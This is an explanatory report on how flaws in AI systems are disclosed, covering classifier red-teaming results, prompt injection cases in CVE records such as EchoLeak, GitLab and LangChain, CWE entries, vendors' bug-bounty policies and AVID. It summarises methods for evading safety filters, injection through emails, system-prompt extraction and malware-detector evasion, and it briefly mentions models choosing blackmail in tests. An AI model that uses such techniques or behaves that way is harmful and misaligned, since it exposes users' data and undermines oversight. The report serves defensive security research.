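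Further testing found ways around the filters, which had examined users' requests and the model's answers separately. Attackers could break up or disguise harmful content so that neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous on its own. Some of these attacks also made the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker might therefore get past the filter and still receive a poor answer, but the difference between the two results suggests that attacks with a smaller loss of accuracy are possible.

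Cunningham and colleagues developed a successor that reads each answer together with the request. They paid people to attack several versions of the system and try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk finding if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The figures for the final version come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

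| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Filter that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Cheap first filter, stronger second one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Having the filters read both sides of a conversation together roughly halved the rate of findings but increased the computing they needed by about 50%. The final version needs less because it first runs a simple check on calculations that the model performs anyway, and sends only suspicious conversations to a more demanding filter. It adds about 1% to the computing and refuses about 0.05% of harmless requests, which is about 500 a day for a service that receives a million.

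The evidence that the final version is safer than the first is weaker than it appears in the table, because it rests on a single finding. At the first version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 findings on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation treats queries as independent, but attackers learn from their failures. The versions also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards during the experiments.

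The success rate per query is also a poor measure of security against persistent attackers, who can reuse whatever works. The time to the first success is probably a better one. Four of the 13 attacks on the first design got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. One attack did so against the filter that reads both sides, and it took 100 hours to find.

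Results also depend on how testers search. In the paid programme, nobody found an attack that made the two-stage version answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, meaning methods that work on most questions in a field, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak for the final version after more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

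The filters are a mitigation, because the model behind them can still produce the forbidden answers. Unlike further training, updating a filter does not change the model's weights, so it does not risk new side effects in the model's other behaviour.

### Whether prompt injection can be removed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, writes that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between a developer's instructions and untrusted text.

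ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) summarises the view of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Security teams would normally call such a total mitigation a fix. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that the agency urges developers to treat models as "confusable deputies", meaning systems with authority that an outsider can trick them into misusing. Developers should therefore limit what a model can do once someone has tricked it.

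The NCSC bases its judgement on the design of current models, and a future design might separate instructions from data. Chen and colleagues' experiment is consistent with that judgement so far. The worst behaviour in their simulated conversations was scored from 1 (safe) to 10. For prompt injection, the best method reduced the average score from 8.7 to 2.1, which is a large improvement but does not remove the flaw. The model was small, and the opponent was an AI that invented new scenarios. A skilled person who studied the repaired model might attack it more successfully.

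### What a supplier could call fixed

Ghost could tell its users that version 6.19.1 fixed the SQL injection bug. The closest equivalent for Claude Sonnet 4 would be a statement that extra training reduced the model's harmful choices from 22% to about 1% of attempts on three named tests. This is a mitigation rather than a complete fix, which fits RAND's description of many AI vulnerabilities as only partly patchable. A customer would also need to know how many attempts the supplier made, whether the improvement held on tests outside the training, and how the repair affected harmless requests. For an attack, the supplier should report success rates for a single attempt and for many attempts.

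Even a careful statement of this kind applies only to the version tested. Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted mostly of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues say this was enough while people used the models mainly for chat, but it was not enough for Claude 4 models that used tools such as email. The assessment that exposed this problem also found increased susceptibility to jailbreaks.

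Later training may preserve a repair or undo it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived further training aimed at harmless behaviour. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs would survive extensive training on other tasks. The same repair may also work differently on another model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical final training could adopt different values if they had earlier trained on different documents about their intended behaviour.

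A supplier therefore has to repeat the old tests on each new version enough times to detect a change in the failure rate. It also needs new tests that it did not use in training, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on the blackmail test but still misbehaved elsewhere.

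## AI cases in the CVE and CWE lists

Apple assigned CVE-2019-8760 to a flaw in the trained models behind Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone when the camera recognises the owner's face. In the iOS 13 security notes of September 2019, Apple wrote that a three-dimensional model made to look like the owner might unlock the phone, and that it had addressed the issue "by improving Face ID machine learning models". It mentioned no attacks on real users.

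Both the flaw and the fix in the Face ID case were in the model, which is unusual among AI-related CVE records. The case fitted the scheme easily because Apple makes the phone, the operating system and the model, and assigns CVE IDs for its own products. The model also ships with the operating system, so owners could tell from their iOS version whether they were affected. The case seems to pass NVIDIA's two tests for a model CVE, since Face ID failed at its purpose by unlocking for a sculpture, and the problem was specific to one product. However, NVIDIA makes an exception only for backdoors, and nobody had planted one in Face ID.

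It is harder to judge how complete the fix was. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger can unlock someone's phone at less than one in a million, but that figure doesn't cover sculpted heads. The notes give no figures for how often such heads worked before the update or how many Apple tried afterwards. The new model may reject all sculpted heads, or only those that resemble the one in the report.

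### A spam filter and a malware detector

Cattell and colleagues describe a different case, CVE-2019-20634, as the first CVE for an issue caused by a machine learning model, although Apple's notes came out six months earlier. It concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, which gave incoming messages a spam score and wrote it into the message headers, technical lines that most mail programs hide. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), someone who collected the scores could build a copy of the classifier, learn from it what earns a good score, and write malicious messages accordingly. The record appeared on 30 March 2020, eleven days after CERT/CC's note on gradient descent, VU#425163.

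The record combines two problems. The product disclosed its scores, and carefully written messages could fool the filter. The remedies dealt only with the first. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) recommends a setting that stops mail for non-existent recipients from bouncing back with scores attached. Customers could also remove the scores from all messages, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective. Neither change alters the spam engine, MLX, and Proofpoint listed every version of the product as affected.

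Proofpoint disputed how much the copy would help an attacker. It updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy would presumably go out of date. Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusts its scoring for each recipient in real time, and Proofpoint said this engine was not susceptible. Cattell and colleagues add that building a useful copy takes a very large number of scored messages, both good and bad.

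Proofpoint gave the flaw a CVSS score of 3.7, which is "low". It counted a small loss of confidentiality and no harm to integrity, so the score covers the disclosure but not the malicious mail that the disclosure could help deliver. Counting a small harm to integrity as well would raise the score to 4.8, which is "medium". Proofpoint had some grounds for leaving out that harm, because MLX looks only for spam and other parts of the product block viruses. Proofpoint also acknowledged that working exploit code existed, but it reported no attacks on customers.

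NIST filed the flaw under CWE-697, "Incorrect Comparison". The category poorly describes a product that revealed too much, and a designer who looked it up would learn little about protecting a model's scores.

A flaw in a malware detector from the company Cylance seems more serious. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that it could alter malicious files so that Cylance's machine learning model rated them as harmless. The method worked on most of the malware the firm tried. Cylance changed the model and the software around it, removing the inputs that were easiest to manipulate and adding checks for tampering. CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, but according to Cattell and colleagues the flaw never received a CVE ID.

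On consequences alone, Cylance's flaw had a stronger case for a CVE number than Proofpoint's, because an antivirus program that accepts malware leaves the whole computer exposed. But Proofpoint's product disclosed information that it could have withheld, which is a familiar kind of security bug, while Cylance's detector only made classification errors, as every detector does. The current CVE rule on "inherently imperfect detection" would support not giving Cylance's flaw a number, unless a CNA decided that a detector with such a general weakness was "fundamentally ineffective".

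Face ID is also an imperfect detector, but Apple treated the sculpted-head attack as a vulnerability in its own product and assigned it a CVE ID. The supplier's attitude may therefore explain part of the difference. Cattell and colleagues conclude that the existing disclosure system has no precedents for weighing the impact of such flaws.

### Prompt injection in applications

In 2024 Cattell and colleagues wrote that MITRE recognised two machine learning CVEs, the Proofpoint one and CVE-2023-29374. The second is in LangChain, a library for building applications around language models. Versions up to 0.0.131 included an arithmetic component that prompted the model to write a short program and then ran whatever the model wrote. Anyone who could get text to the model might therefore be able to run their own code on the application's server. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8, and researchers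 had demonstrated it publicly before the CVE record appeared.

LangChain's developers later replaced the general programming language with a calculator that accepts only numerical expressions. The calculator can only do arithmetic, so this removes the danger even if the model follows an attacker's instructions every time. A security team doesn't have to compare failure rates before and after the change, which makes LangChain an easier case than Face ID, even though the attack involves a language model.

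CVE-2024-3303 is a flaw in GitLab that let attackers extract private discussions through prompt injection. GitLab scored it 6.4, or "medium". It affected versions starting with 16.0, from May 2023, and GitLab released three corrected versions in February 2025. Customers who ran their own copy could look up their version and update, as Ghost's users did. The public description omits what GitLab changed. The fix is probably complete if GitLab stopped the assistant from combining private text with an attacker's text, but the attack may still work sometimes if GitLab only reworded the assistant's instructions.

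EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. The research group Aim Labs found that an outsider could make Copilot disclose internal information by sending an email with instructions that Copilot would later follow. The recipient did not have to click on anything. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical) and fixed it on its own servers before publishing the CVE record in June 2025, about five months after Aim Labs reported the flaw. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

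Copilot's users had no version to check and nothing to install. Security practitioners call a CVE entry like this a "No Action CVE". According to the CVE Program's board notes for December 2024, Microsoft introduced the practice for cloud services in June 2024, and Google had since followed. The board worried that other CNAs might misunderstand what the practice required of them.

Although a record of this kind can't lead to a patch, it could prompt a company that used Copilot in early 2025 to search its logs for signs of a leak, or a buyer to ask Microsoft what it had changed. The record would be less useful if a later Copilot update brought the flaw back, because without version numbers it would be hard to tell which period was affected.

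The GitLab and Microsoft records both describe private data leaving a named product, which is a security breach under either definition of a vulnerability, so neither company needed to show that its language model had stopped following malicious instructions.

### Entries from 2026

CIRCL's copy of the Common Weakness Enumeration links 29 CVE records to the entry on prompt injection. The two newest, from November 2026, both name an application as the affected product.

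CVE-2026-126767 concerns REMS, an OpsTree monitoring product that includes a chat assistant. A logged-in user could get the assistant to reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The record lists versions up to 1.0.0 as affected and does not list a fixed version. CISA noted in the record that a demonstration of the attack exists.

The security impact is smaller than in the other prompt injection cases because the leaked text belongs to the developer, not to another customer. According to the record, an attacker who knows the instructions can write better prompt injections. Whether that makes the leak a vulnerability depends on whether the developer meant the instructions to be secret. The security company VulnCheck assigned the CVE number, so the record doesn't establish what OpsTree intended.

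The other record, CVE-2026-123653, covers the DeepSeek-Reasonix tool. It identifies a single function, which collects documents for the model to read, and links to a demonstration that mentions command execution. Command execution sounds much worse than revealing hidden instructions, but both flaws score 5.3 under CVSS version 4.0.

The Reasonix record also shows that version information can be uncertain. Its description covers everything up to version 2.52.0, but its list of affected versions starts at 2.0. The original submission concerned version 1.17.8, which is not on the list, so scanning software that relied on the list would miss that version.

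DeepSeek is also the name of a family of models, but the affected product is the tool built around one. Likewise, the next two flaws affect Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, rather than the Claude model. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* lists CVE-2026-21852, which could expose a user's data, and advises updating to version 2.0.65. An earlier flaw, CVE-2025-54795, let someone slip commands past the tool until version 1.0.20 fixed it. Updating is easy, but Expel reports that scanning technology covered only 44% of the Claude entries in its list, so some companies may not learn they need the update.

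Neither November record includes the attack's success rate. This hardly matters for Reasonix if the new code keeps untrusted documents away from the model, but it could matter a great deal for REMS, because telling the assistant more firmly to keep its instructions secret might make the leak rarer without preventing it.

### AI weaknesses in CWE

CWE added an entry for machine learning, CWE-1039, in 2018, before any of these cases received a number. It covers automatic recognition that fails to detect or handle adversarial inputs, which someone has subtly altered to get a wrong answer. The entry would apply to the T-shirt that hides its wearer, and it is close to what CERT/CC's analysts had in mind for VU#425163.

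Later entries deal mostly with language models and other generative AI, which produces new text or images:

| Entry | Type of mistake | Where a developer would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | Recognition that handles manipulated input badly | The model, or checks around it |
| CWE-1426 | Using AI output without checking it properly | The application |
| CWE-1427 | Building prompts in which outside text can pass for instructions | Mostly the application |
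| CWE-1434 | Insecure settings for how a model generates its output | The configuration |

People who find a new type of weakness can submit it to CWE. According to Cisco, a working group on AI discusses which submissions are within scope before anyone writes a formal entry. CWE's July 2024 release added CWE-1426 and updated CWE-1039 as an AI-related weakness. It also added an example to the older entry on command injection, showing how an attacker can manipulate a model's output to run commands. The flaw in LangChain's arithmetic component would have illustrated CWE-1426 well, but the category did not exist when the flaw became public in 2023.

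CWE-1427 took longer to be added. According to its history in the Common Weakness Enumeration, two people proposed material on prompt injection in March and August 2023. The security company Praetorian made a fuller submission in June 2024, and the entry became part of version 4.16 later that year. The editors have revised it four times since, most recently in October 2026, and still mark it as incomplete.

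Under the current text of CWE-1427, another category may be more accurate if the main problem is a jailbreak or an application that took text from a source it should not have trusted. The second exception matters for EchoLeak, which depended on an email from a stranger. The Reasonix record addresses this by listing both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers programs that accept untrusted data along with trusted data.

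A type of weakness can enter the CWE list even when people dispute whether a particular model has a vulnerability, because a CWE entry only describes a mistake that products can contain. Nobody has to identify the owner, show that a particular product has violated its security policy, or state which versions are affected. The entry also never has to be closed, which was one reason CERT/CC's analysts preferred CWE for gradient descent.

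Under CWE-1039, the weakness is "inadequate detection or handling" of adversarial inputs, not the existence of such inputs. A company that connects an easily fooled camera to a door lock has handled them inadequately, but one that uses the same camera to count visitors may not have. This wording avoids the question of whether every neural network is vulnerable, but it leaves "inadequate" undefined. To apply the entry to a real product, an assessor would again need to know how often the product fails and what happens when it does.

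CWE-1427 also allows for more than one origin. Most of its text is about application design and input checking, but it adds that the weakness can arise in training "if training does not account for potentially malicious inputs". The entry could therefore apply to a model as well as to the software around it. It recommends testing a system with known attacks adapted to that system, because design review works best when combined with such tests.

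### The CVE AI Working Group

The CVE program began its own work on the question in spring 2024, when its board held a workshop after a security conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. Participants applied a draft of the new CNA rules to examples of AI "vulnerabilities" and discussed which ones should get CVE IDs. According to the CVE Program's April notes, they found "no reason that we cannot assign CVE IDs" to vulnerabilities in large language models.

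The next steps were informal. In June the board decided to set up a temporary group on AI, and the CVE Program's notes mention that CWE had already launched one. By August the CVE group was meeting regularly, although the board had never voted to create it, and a member asked whether it needed a vote and a charter. The CVE Program recorded four topics that the group was considering:

- bugs in AI tools, which it regarded as straightforward;
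- whether output of poor quality can be a vulnerability;
- whether an organisation has found a vulnerability if it takes a model trained on medical conditions, uses it for business and gets bad results;
- how to describe the affected version of a service that its supplier updates every day or more often.

LangChain and Claude Code belong under the first topic, and EchoLeak raises the fourth. The second and third seem easier to answer. Under the current rules, an error with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, which would exclude most poor answers. In the medical example, the organisation's choice of model also caused the problem, so the supplier would have little to fix.

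The new rules gave the group only general guidance. The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024) reports that at an October 2024 workshop, board member Art Manion described the rules as technology-neutral and open to AI, and emphasised the role of judgement. Difficult cases require judgement, but two CNAs can then reach opposite decisions about the same behaviour. In December one board member called for clear limits soon, before outside organisations decided the scope of AI CVEs. By then, the CVE Program notes, the group had 30 members and had prepared a survey on which AI problems should receive IDs.

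The guidance took most of 2025. In January the group was drafting a document on the program's position, and board members wanted to explain the reasoning in blog posts so the result would surprise no one (CVE Program minutes). At the end of April, the group planned to review the first draft of a "playbook" and a proposal for tagging AI-related records on 12 May (CVE Program, 2025). Such tags might have prevented the disagreement over which machine learning CVE came first. According to later CVE Program minutes, the first draft was expected on 7 July, and the group had collected a sample of existing AI-related CVEs to discuss with the people responsible for CWE and CVSS.

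*No CVE, No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, describes one of the group's early conclusions. A prompt injection that only gets past a model's detection of bad requests should generally not receive a CVE ID, but one that leads to a conventional weakness can. The LangChain, GitLab and EchoLeak cases qualify by that standard because the attacks let the attacker run code or steal data. A jailbreak that produces a forbidden answer does not qualify. REMS is a borderline case because the attacker obtains only the assistant's instructions.

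The draft playbook reached the board on 1 October 2025. It focused on prompt injection and on deserialization bugs, in which loading a stored model file runs code hidden inside it. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the board raised the need to distinguish vulnerabilities precisely from weaknesses and exploits. There was also broad support for publishing case studies of different kinds of CVEs. The format was undecided between a white paper and a blog post.

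The group's view that most issues arise in applications rather than models doesn't contradict the 2024 workshop, since a model can still be eligible for an ID. But the evidence for "most" may be somewhat circular. If the group relied on its sample of existing CVEs, it was looking at problems to which a CNA had already agreed to assign an ID. CNAs find it easiest to assign IDs to flaws in products that have a version and a fix, and applications usually have both. Jailbreaks without IDs would be missing from such a sample however common they were.

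The CVE Program's minutes from the end of October 2025 list AI-related vulnerabilities among the topics that needed deeper coverage at the next workshop for CNAs. It is unclear whether the program has published a final playbook since then. The notes on its July 2026 forum do not mention one (CVE Program, 2026), but that forum was mainly about the large number of reports from people who use AI to search for bugs. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial for leading AI companies, also concerns bugs that AI finds, not flaws in AI.

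## Counts of AI-related CVE records and vendors' disclosure policies

In July 2022, CSET and Stanford University held a workshop on AI vulnerabilities with security specialists, machine learning researchers and lawyers. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) wrote up the results in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*. As of September 2022, they knew of only one entry in the National Vulnerability Database about a flaw in a machine learning model, the one for Proofpoint's spam filter. They missed at least one other, for the Face ID flaw that Apple had published in 2019. CVE records had no tag for AI, so anyone who wanted a count had to search the descriptions and decide case by case.

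### Sorting 128,000 records with language models

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of language-model agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The agents followed an actor-critic pattern, in which one agent proposes an answer and another looks for faults in it. They sorted the records into three categories, then sorted the adversarial ones further using a list of attack types from NIST, the US standards institute.

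| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| Conventional bugs in the software used to build and run AI | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI, meaning attacks on the AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |

Two thirds of the AI-related records describe conventional bugs. Part of the difference between the 670 adversarial records and the single entry of 2022 comes from differing definitions. Musser and colleagues counted only flaws in models, while Maugeri's adversarial category would presumably include EchoLeak, whose record names an application.

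Small errors matter a lot when a category is this rare. If the agents had wrongly labelled just 0.5% of the ordinary records as adversarial, about 630 records, nearly the whole category, would be mistakes. A critic may also miss the same errors as the actor, especially if both run on the same model. Checking for missed cases is laborious too. By the rule of three, someone who reread 1,000 rejected records and found no mistakes still could not rule out about 380 missed cases among all 126,000.

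The agents could also make mistakes because CVE descriptions are short and may not mention the model's role in the problem. Maugeri recommends writing more detailed records, using more capable language models and drawing on linked material such as vendors' full advisories. Some of NIST's attack types hardly appeared in the records, perhaps because they are rare in practice or because few people look for them.

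### A count about twice as high

*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, which Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues wrote for the security company Trend Micro, used a similar method. They filtered CVE records by keyword, then had a language model check the matches. They found 6,086 AI-related records from 2018 to 2025.

| Year | All CVE records | AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18,672 | 178 | 0.95% |
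| 2019 | 19,200 | 201 | 1.05% |
| 2020 | 19,776 | 194 | 0.98% |
| 2021 | 22,304 | 539 | 2.42% |
| 2022 | 26,491 | 569 | 2.15% |
| 2023 | 29,357 | 692 | 2.36% |
| 2024 | 40,844 | 1,583 | 3.87% |
| 2025 | 48,164 | 2,130 | 4.42% |

From 2021 to 2024, an average of 2.8% of CVE records were AI-related, compared with 1.57% in Maugeri's data. The two periods are probably almost the same, since these four years contain about 119,000 records and Maugeri's data contains only slightly more.

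Much of the gap seems to come from graphics chips, which both video games and AI models use. Girnus and colleagues counted flaws in the chips' drivers and related software as AI vulnerabilities, and these make up 51% of their total. The remaining 2,959 records are about 1.3% of all CVE records from 2018 to 2025, which is close to Maugeri's figure. Whether to count the graphics flaws is a judgment call, and including them roughly doubles the total.

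The jump in 2021 shows how much the number of AI-related CVE records depends on who is looking for vulnerabilities. Girnus and colleagues attribute it to Google's systematic audit of TensorFlow, its software for building models. Google had searched TensorFlow more thoroughly, and the software had presumably not become much less secure within a year.

Girnus and colleagues had a weakness type for only 664 of the records. The most common was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in visitors' browsers. The rest of the top ten are also long-established types of software bug, and neither prompt injection nor manipulated input to a classifier is among them. But prompt injection has had its own CWE entry only since late 2024, so CNAs would have filed earlier cases under other entries.

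Few of these vulnerabilities appear to have led to attacks. Expel tracked more than 1,250 CVE records from 50 AI vendors and found evidence of exploitation for 4.2%, or roughly 50. Some attacks go unnoticed, so the true share may be higher.

### Counts from 2026

Shares measured in 2025 may already be out of date. Monthly disclosures of all vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on that company's threat research. The security company Kaspersky recorded a tenfold increase in vulnerabilities for AI services in the first half of the year, according to *AI vulnerabilities grew 10-fold in the first half of this year* (Gibson, 2026). Girnus and colleagues had forecast much slower growth, with 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related records for the whole of 2026, at most 69% more than in 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable,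 however, because Kaspersky's category covers AI and language-model services.

AI has also become a major finder of bugs in other software. *SoK* (2026), a study of language models in vulnerability research, estimates that the number of records crediting an AI system as the finder grew 8.8-fold a year between July 2025 and September 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 14.8. Most of these bugs are unrelated to AI models, such as the Ghost bug, which a researcher working with Claude reported. A keyword search for the names of AI models could easily confuse bugs found by AI with bugs involving AI models, and the error would grow as AI finds more bugs.

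### Security problems without a CVE ID

Developers often discuss security problems in public without anyone requesting a CVE ID. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and linked GitHub projects. Only about 1% contained words such as "vulnerability" or "CVE". They labelled about 800 posts by hand and used most of them to train a small language model to recognise security problems described in other words. With its help, they identified 312,868 security discussions, 14% of the total. Only 320 of these, about one in 1,000, were linked to a CVE ID.

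The 99.9% figure can't be read as the share of AI vulnerabilities without a CVE number. In a sample the researchers checked, 13.3% of the posts were not about security. Their definition is also broad, and the largest group of problems in the sample concerned incompatible software, such as a model that crashed because of an unrecognised file type. Several discussions can also concern the same event. After attackers hid cryptocurrency-mining software in Ultralytics, a widely used AI package, users reported it in several projects that depended on the package.

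The sample nevertheless contained many problems that CVE records seldom cover. Nguyen and colleagues counted 164 mentions of problems with a model's inputs or outputs, but only 33 mentions of remedies for models, such as safer prompts or content filters. Conventional bugs had remedies much more often.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined how developers use 16,977 vulnerable models and found about 21,000 references to them in more than 5,000 code repositories. There are roughly eight times as many of these models as there are AI-related CVE records in Maugeri's count, but one unsafe file format can affect thousands of models, and under the CVE rules, products that share vulnerable code share an ID. The study also found that developers often rely on the default security settings of the software that loads a model, or turn off the safeguards, so scanning the model file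 alone cannot show how exposed a product is.

### Why a low count is hard to interpret

A low number of CVE records for model flaws could mean that the flaws are rare, that few people report them, or that the rules exclude them. Rarity is not a plausible explanation for jailbreaks, because GAO's staff got past the safeguards on all four platforms they tested. The rules are a better explanation. If CNAs follow the CVE working group's early view that a forbidden answer alone should not receive an ID, such jailbreaks will continue to have almost no CVE records, however common they are.

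Several participants in the 2022 workshop thought that AI vulnerabilities attract more attention than ordinary ones, which also discourages companies from disclosing them. Musser and colleagues add that some organisations may prefer not to learn about flaws in their own systems. The participants disagreed about whether to disclose flaws that have no patch. One thought secrecy might be better in such cases, because publication would help attackers. Another argued that users need to know about a lasting flaw so they can protect themselves, and that keeping it secret makes little sense if no patch is coming.

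### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues took 264 companies from the product lists of the market research firm Gartner and looked for each one's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. A bug bounty pays outsiders for valid reports. They found that 40% of the vendors ran one, 16% accepted reports under a published policy but paid nothing, and 8% offered only a contact address. They found no reporting channel for the other 36%.

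Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their disclosure policies. Companies that develop models did much better than the rest. About half mentioned AI, and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science platform vendors.

Each acceptance rate in the study is a share of the policies that mention a given problem. The last column below gives the same counts as a share of all 264 vendors.

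| Kind of report | Accepted / mentioned | Share of mentions | Share of all vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 of 10 | 90% | 3.4% |
| Data poisoning | 6 of 7 | 86% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial examples (subtly altered inputs) | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1.5% |
| Prompt injection | 10 of 14 | 71% | 3.8% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 of 22 | 45% | 3.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 of 11 | 27% | 1.1% |
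| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 of 7 | 14% | 0.4% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but one in seven is 14%. The numbers are so small that if one more vendor had rejected adversarial examples, the share accepting them would have fallen from 80% to 60%. The order of the list is more informative than the percentages, since it shows that vendors prefer reports about model theft to reports about model outputs.

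Vendors were most willing to accept reports that name the security violation an attacker could cause, such as unauthorised access to another customer's data. Their policies covered 29 of the 32 problems described this way. A prompt injection that leaks private files could therefore qualify as a data breach even if the policy excludes prompt injection by name. This is close to the outcome view of vulnerabilities.

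Vendors rejected reports for reasons that match those in the earlier disputes over CVE IDs. Eight vendors wanted a demonstrated impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five said it could not be reproduced and two said they could not patch it. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. That seems a fair reason for a security team to treat them differently from data theft, but it does not apply when someone uses the model's answer to harm other people.

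Thirty-three bug bounty programs published what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other bugs, nine paid more than for most bugs of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a conventional one.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues divide the vendors into three profiles:

- Proactive vendors (46, or 17%) explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Another 29, including Apple and NVIDIA, add AI to their ordinary policies, and eight, including OpenAI, direct people to a separate channel that pays nothing.
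- Silent vendors (115, or 44%) have a reporting channel but have not updated their policies for AI.
- Restrictive vendors (103, or 39%) reject AI reports or have no reporting channel.

"Restrictive" is a misleading name for the last group, because only seven of its members explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no channel for reporting any kind of bug, and some may be young companies. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI flaws may also be willing to accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has such a policy, but it has patched a prompt injection bug that let an attacker run code. Someone who found a similar bug in another such vendor's product would have to guess whether the vendor wanted to hear about it.

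Vendors were slow to add some well-known attacks to their disclosure policies. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor stated that it accepted reports of such attacks until 2023, when Google and Microsoft did.

### Policies compared with incidents

To see whether the policies cover the problems that occur in practice, Piao and colleagues matched 47 of the vendors to 320 incidents from before 2025 in the AI Incident Database. Their figures put content safety problems (discrimination, toxic content and misinformation) at 41% of the incidents, although they conclude that these were the majority. Yet only about 5% of vendors accept reports on content safety. Security attacks and a lack of capability or robustness together made up 29% of the incidents, and privacy breaches 11%.

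The database relies heavily on news reports, which favour visible events such as a chatbot's racist answer over data leaks that a company may fix without telling the public. The comparison is also between incidents and types of flaw, and a single flaw can cause many incidents. The comparison supports the claim that disclosure policies leave out many publicly reported harms, but it does not show that content safety is a larger problem than security.

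Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors at least track content-safety problems through separate reporting channels, though they don't recommend accepting all reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. They also suggest that companies building on someone else's model pass relevant reports on to its developer.

### OpenAI's bug bounties since 2025

The policies in the study date from August 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI has since widened what it pays for. On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. For example, it covers attacks in which text from an outsider causes a user's AI agent to leak data or take a harmful action. To qualify, such an attack must work at least 50% of the time.

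A minimum success rate is a sensible way to deal with variable outputs, but 50% is high for a security test because attackers can repeat an attack that usually fails. The announcement also does not specify the number of attempts. With ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would still reach the threshold about 37% of the time.

The public programme still excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI pays for some of them privately. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited selected researchers to find one prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) made a later version of this contest permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so their findings are unlikely to appear in any public count.

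Vendors can still pay more for conventional bugs. OpenAI raised its top bug bounty to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

Bug bounties also receive a growing number of reports. GitHub split its programme into public and private schemes after receiving a large number of AI-generated submissions (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Reports about model behaviour could be especially time-consuming to check, because confirming a claimed success rate takes many attempts, even though an AI system can write the claim in seconds.

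## The AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts many of the failures that CVE records and vendors' policies leave out. The definition in AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* covers both security holes that an attacker can exploit and unintentional failures, such as demographic bias or outputs that change too much when the input changes slightly. A biased lending model would therefore qualify, although it should not receive a CVE ID.

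Volunteer engineers, hackers and researchers started AVID in 2022. In *Introducing AVID v0.1*, Majumdar announced the first release, which contained 13 vulnerabilities and five reports. AVID's parent organisation is the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a US nonprofit. NIST (2024) lists ARVA among the first members of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, alongside companies such as Apple and Anthropic. Other catalogues have copied the CVE idea, including CVE-AI, which collects reports on openly available models. AVID has the most developed record format and taxonomy of these catalogues.

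AVID has two kinds of record. A vulnerability describes a recurring failure mode, and Majumdar compares it to a CVE entry. A report documents one occurrence, with evidence. AVID's *Database* divides reports into four types, from the least quantitative evidence to the most:

- an Issue rests on one sample or a handful;
- an Advisory rests on several incidents;
- a Measurement has data and a metric;
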